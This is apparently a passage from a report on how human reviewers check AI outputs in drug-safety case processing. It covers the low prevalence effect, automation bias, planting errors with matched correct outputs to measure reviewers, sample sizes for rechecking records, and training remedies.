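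Another explanation for missed rare targets is that people's minds wander. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, compared how often 60 people's minds wandered while they searched for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of trials, and attribute most misses of rare targets to this. If they are right, shorter review sessions might help more than advice to be sceptical.

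### Why better software may be harder to check

None of these experiments involved comparing text with a source document, so applying them to case processing is an inference. If the effect carries over, better software still leaves fewer errors after review, but the improvement is smaller than the drop in the AI's error rate suggests. For example, if the AI's error rate falls from 5% to 1% and the reviewer's catch rate falls with it from 80% to 56%, the number of AI errors she misses per 1,000 outputs falls from 10 to about 4. If her catch rate had stayed at 80%, she would have missed 2.

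How rare errors seem also depends on whether the reviewer counts them per data point, per record or by type. In use case A of the CIOMS report, reviewers corrected 2.4 of the 69.4 data points in an average record. If those errors were spread at random, about 91% of records would contain at least one, and a reviewer would be unlikely to come to expect flawless records. At an error rate of 0.1% per data point, only about 7% of records would contain one. A particular type of error, such as a missing suspect drug, could be rare at either rate.

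Software that raises many false alarms can cause the same problem. In the Uppsala Monitoring Centre podcast interview *How to use artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance, part 1*, the centre's head of research, Niklas Norén, describes tools that flagged nearly every duplicate report but also huge numbers of reports that weren't duplicates. The people who checked the flags grew numb and missed real duplicates. Norén says his field has seen this happen, but he gives no figures. The reviewers in his example had to spot rare correct flags, whereas reviewers of accurate software have to spot rare wrong outputs.

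Rarity can also have the opposite effect. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments by Levari and colleagues in which people sorted items into categories without learning whether they were right. As one category became rarer, people widened their idea of what belonged in it. A reviewer who rarely sees a wrong MedDRA term might likewise start to treat acceptable neighbouring terms as errors, in which case more accurate software would increase the rate at which she wrongly overrides it.

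Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift towards answering "no target" when people received feedback after every trial, probably because it kept reminding them that targets were rare. A reviewer who never learns whether her decisions were right may therefore be less prone to the low prevalence effect than people in many laboratory studies. A message after every case confirming that the AI was right could make the effect worse.

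### Planted targets at airports and in the laboratory

Airports have planted targets for years using threat image projection, which many countries require. The system inserts a picture of a gun or explosive into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. When the screener reports it, the system immediately shows that the threat was fictitious. Managers use the results to monitor each screener, and screeners who fall below a monthly standard have to take remedial training.

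Becker and colleagues cite research in which airports that had adopted the system detected more threats than airports that had not. Screeners also found the work more engaging. These results are encouraging, but early adopters may differ from other airports in staff or training. Performance data are classified, so outsiders can hardly check how well the system works or which settings work best.

Becker and colleagues tested the idea in a controlled experiment in which 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls. A T appeared in 10% of 250 ordinary displays. In some blocks the researchers added 50 displays with feedback, either scattered among the others or grouped in the middle. The students then found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, and both arrangements worked about equally well. False alarms stayed below 2.2%.

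In a second experiment, 160 students looked for both a T and an O. When every planted target was of one kind, students found more real targets of that kind and no more of the other. Eye tracking in a third experiment showed that students looked first at items resembling the target planted most often, which may explain the result. Planted errors in case processing could have the same limitation. Reviewers who keep finding planted wrong dates may check dates more carefully and still overlook a missing drug.

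A fourth experiment compared planted targets with and without feedback. In blocks with planted targets, students found 79% of the target type that was planted more often, compared with 71% in blocks without planted targets. This improvement appeared even without feedback. Becker and colleagues conclude that planting works mainly by making targets seem more common. They still recommend feedback, partly because without it, people who miss a planted target would never know it was there.

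If so, a company would need to plant many more errors to keep reviewers alert than to measure how well they catch errors. In their first experiment, Becker and colleagues scattered two planted targets among the ordinary displays for every real target. In a set of 1,000 AI outputs with 5 real errors, a company would have to add 106 wrong outputs to raise the share of errors to 10%, which would give reviewers about 11% more outputs to check.

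It is also unclear whether planting errors makes people better at telling right from wrong or just more willing to say that something is wrong. Becker and colleagues lean towards the first explanation because the students found more targets without raising more false alarms. But people seldom mistake an L for a T, and false alarms were too rare to measure sensitivity well. Wolfe and colleagues had earlier tried seven remedies for the low prevalence effect. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also increased false alarms. Seriousness and coding decisions leave more room for doubt than Ts and Ls, so a company that plants errors should expect some increase in wrongful overrides.

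Planting errors also competes with other uses of people's time. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserting "catch trials" did not improve sensitivity compared with having two people screen each image. But double screening is expensive, and Becker and colleagues note that experiments have produced conflicting results on whether it reduces the low prevalence effect.

In another remedy, Taylor and colleagues asked people which item looked most like the target, instead of whether there was a target, and the low prevalence effect disappeared. The effect returned when Gillies and Kosovicheva made the task more practical by also asking whether that item really was the target. A company could similarly ask reviewers to name the field most likely to be wrong in each record. This might make them look harder, but they would still have to decide whether to change that field.

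### Planting errors among safety reports

CIOMS suggests using mock data or "injection of simulated false positive outputs" in a training environment to combat automation bias. Taken literally, this would include an event that the software wrongly added to a record but not one that it left out. Becker and colleagues' results suggest that practice with wrongly added events may do little to help reviewers catch omissions. A company could cover omissions by taking a correct record, such as a corrected version of the one from Leeds, and deleting trimethoprim from the form while leaving it in the doctor's letter.

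Planting errors in live records is riskier:

- If a reviewer accepts a planted "non-serious" label and nobody removes it, a real patient's report could miss its 15-day deadline.
- An invented case could reach a regulator's database and count as evidence about a drug.
- A reviewer who suspects that a real error is a test might not report it to the people who maintain the software.
- Every planted case takes time away from real ones, which matters most in the week before a deadline.

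Airports avoid the first two problems because the weapon exists only on the screen. A company could copy this by showing the reviewer a wrong value while the database keeps the AI's original output. As soon as she signed off, the software would have to reveal the test and block submission until she had reviewed the original. But a failure of this safeguard could corrupt a safety record, so it is safer to use closed cases in a separate training system.

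In a training system, reviewers know they are being tested and may try harder than usual. Norén says in the interview that people's error rates should be measured in real working conditions, where they get hungry, bored and distracted. A company could come closer to these conditions by mixing the test cases into an ordinary shift, in a copy of the usual software that cannot submit anything.

### Estimating the errors that remain

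Suppose reviewers catch 28 of 40 planted errors. Their estimated catch rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 55% to 82%. If they also corrected 14 real errors in the same period, there were probably about 20 real errors (14 / 0.70), of which about 6 remain.

The estimate is considerably uncertain, since about 3 real errors would remain with a catch rate of 82% and about 11 with 55%. It also assumes that planted and real errors are equally hard to find. If the planted ones are obvious and reviewers catch only 35% of the real ones, then there were 40 real errors and 26 remain. Past AI errors that were discovered later are therefore better test material than errors invented by a trainer. Even these are probably too easy on average, since the hardest errors remain undiscovered.

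A small number of planted errors is also a poor basis for judging an individual reviewer. Suppose a company copies the airports' monthly standard, gives each reviewer 40 planted errors a month and requires a catch rate of at least 70%. A reviewer whose true catch rate is 80% has about a 4% chance of failing in any month through bad luck, and about a 41% chance of failing at least once in a year. The company would do better to combine several months of results before judging anyone.

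### How many finished cases to recheck

A planted-error test measures reviewers, whereas rechecking finished cases measures the quality of the records. Rechecking needs large samples when errors are rare. The number of cases needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one error is

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − error rate × checker's catch rate)

| Share of cases with an error | Cases needed, perfect checking | Cases needed if the checker misses half of the errors |
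|---|---|---|
| 2% | 149 | 299 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 1,197 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |

A company that finds no errors in 598 cases can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.5% of cases contain one, but only if the checker catches every error. If the checker misses half, the company can only be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. The checker should therefore start from the source document, without seeing the AI output or the first reviewer's verdict.

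The company could draw most of the sample from outputs that would do the most harm if they were wrong, such as "non-serious" and "expected" labels that the reviewer accepted. The Gdańsk case would be in this group. Results from this group would not apply to other outputs, so the company would also need a smaller random sample of the rest.

Random sampling is impractical for some tasks. CIOMS gives the example of a database of one million reports in which 10% have a duplicate. The chance that a random pair of reports is a duplicate is one in 10 million, so a reviewer would have to check about 30 million pairs to have a 95% chance of finding one. Evaluators therefore often add known examples to their test sets. CIOMS warns that this can make software look better than it is, because the added examples may be easier to recognise and are far more common in the test than in real use. It refers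 readers to *Critical appraisal of artificial intelligence for rare-event recognition* (Norén, Meldau and Ellenius, 2025), which uses pharmacovigilance case studies and recommends performance targets that reflect the consequences of each kind of error.

The same warning applies to tests of reviewers. Suppose a reviewer catches 70% of wrong outputs and overrides 2% of correct ones. In a test where half of the outputs are wrong, 97% of her changes are corrections. In real work where 0.5% of outputs are wrong, only 15% of her changes are corrections, even if both rates stay the same. If the low prevalence effect applies to text, she will also catch a smaller share of errors in real work than in a test with many errors.

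### Why planted errors need correct outputs beside them

A reviewer who changed every output would catch every planted error. No company would tolerate this, but the same incentive can lead reviewers to override outputs more often. If planted errors made the earlier reviewer more suspicious but no better at telling right from wrong, her catch rate could rise from 56% to 80% and her wrongful override rate from 1% to 5%.

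| Result per 1,000 real outputs, 10 of them wrong | Before planting | After planting |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 56% | 80% |
| Wrong outputs that she leaves | 4.4 | 2 |
| Correct outputs that she changes to wrong ones | 9.9 | 49.5 |
| Total errors | 14.3 | 51.5 |

Her test score has improved by 24 percentage points, but her records now contain more than three times as many errors. The change would be worthwhile only if a missed error did at least 17 times as much harm as a wrongful override. A company that scored only the planted errors would not notice the increase and might hold her up as an example to her colleagues.

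The remedy is to add correct outputs that look wrong. The "serious" label in the Leeds record is a good example, because an itchy rash seems minor but the man spent a night in hospital. The company would include one such output for every planted error, and measure how often reviewers caught the errors and how often they wrongly overrode the correct outputs. It could find these outputs in old cases where a reviewer overrode the software and the software was later found to be right. It would also need to include ordinary correct outputs, so that reviewers could not assume that anything surprising was part of the test.

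If the planted errors look normal, the two scores together can separate habits that a count of overrides would confuse:

| Reviewer's habit | Wrong outputs that look normal | Correct outputs that look surprising |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts what the software proposes | Misses most | Accepts most |
| Distrusts the software generally | Catches many | Overrides many |
| Follows her own expectations | Misses most | Overrides many |
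| Compares each output with the source | Catches many | Accepts most |

Automation bias should produce the pattern in the first row, and confirmation bias the one in the third. A reviewer who follows her own expectations would do badly on both measures.

Forty surprising but correct outputs would give only a rough measure of a reviewer's wrongful override rate. If she overrode 8 of them, her rate would be 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 10% to 35%. Her rate in ordinary work would be different, because most correct outputs there look unremarkable. If 5% of correct outputs were surprising and she overrode 20% of those and 0.5% of the others, her overall rate would be about 1.5%.

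A planted-error test works only for questions with a settled answer, such as whether a hospital admission meets a seriousness criterion. For causality, a company could test whether reviewers notice the relevant facts, but it should not mark a defensible judgement as wrong.

None of the experiments with planted targets described above included correct items chosen to look wrong, so they cannot show whether a matched set would reduce both biases. Becker and colleagues' first experiment came closest, because half of its grouped displays contained no target and students received feedback on those too. But those displays were not chosen to look wrong, and the students raised almost no false alarms to begin with. A first trial in drug safety could randomly assign reviewers to practise with either planted errors alone or a matched set, then compare both rates on new cases.

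### Warnings, practice and accountability

A warning is the easiest form of training to provide. In Kupfer and colleagues' hiring experiment, a warning led people to check more, and they also rated their own decisions more highly, though this does not mean their decisions were better. Across all participants, those who checked more also chose more suitable applicants, but this is only a correlation. Lyell and colleagues' students were also warned and told to check every alert, yet they still followed almost two thirds of the false ones.

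Explaining automation bias to reviewers may help more than just telling them to verify the software's output. Kupfer and colleagues describe a flight simulation in which some participants learned what automation bias is and were encouraged to verify the system. They performed better than a control group and better than participants who were only prompted to verify. The explanation given to case reviewers should also cover confirmation bias. Otherwise, they may conclude that disagreeing with the software is always the careful choice.

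Practice lets people experience the software's mistakes for themselves. In several process control studies, in which participants supervised a simulated technical system, the automated aid made errors during training. According to Kupfer and colleagues, this made participants check the aid more and rely on it less afterwards. That is useful if they had relied on it too much, but someone who has just seen an aid fail may also reject its next correct suggestion. This is another reason to include surprising but correct outputs in the practice.

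After a planted error, feedback shows the reviewer what she missed and where the evidence was in the source. After a surprising but correct output, it shows her the sentence that justified the label. She is less likely to get the second kind of feedback in ordinary work, because wrongly overriding a correct output usually looks like a successful correction.

Honest feedback is also better than exaggerated feedback, even though exaggeration seems to work in the laboratory. Caruso and colleagues describe a mammography experiment in which exaggerated feedback about misses made people so ready to report cancer that the usual low prevalence effect reversed. The same shift in threshold among case reviewers could add many wrongful overrides to the database. Reviewers who discovered that their employer had invented mistakes would also have good reason to ignore its later feedback.

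Accountability reduced automation bias in flight simulations, but Kupfer and colleagues' reminder of personal responsibility did not increase checking. The effect may therefore depend on what people are held accountable for. Drug companies already know which reports were late, and reviewers are aware of this. A reviewer has a reason to accept the software's output quickly if their manager counts late reports but not wrong ones, and to override it too often if their manager counts only missed errors.

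Recent trials with doctors provide little evidence about which training works best. Qazi and colleagues' 2025 trial had no untrained group. The 2026 follow-up tested cues that doctors saw while working, but did not test what they remembered after the cues were removed.

It is unclear how long these effects last. Becker and colleagues measured the benefit of planted targets while students were still encountering them. Caruso and colleagues report that after a burst of frequent targets with feedback, people remained readier to say "target" in later blocks of the same kind of experiment. Neither result covers the months that a case reviewer might spend with one tool. If planting works mainly by making errors seem common, its effect should fade as reviewers return to long runs of correct outputs. A company could test the same reviewers with fresh matched sets after one, three and six months,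 and repeat the practice when either score starts to fall.
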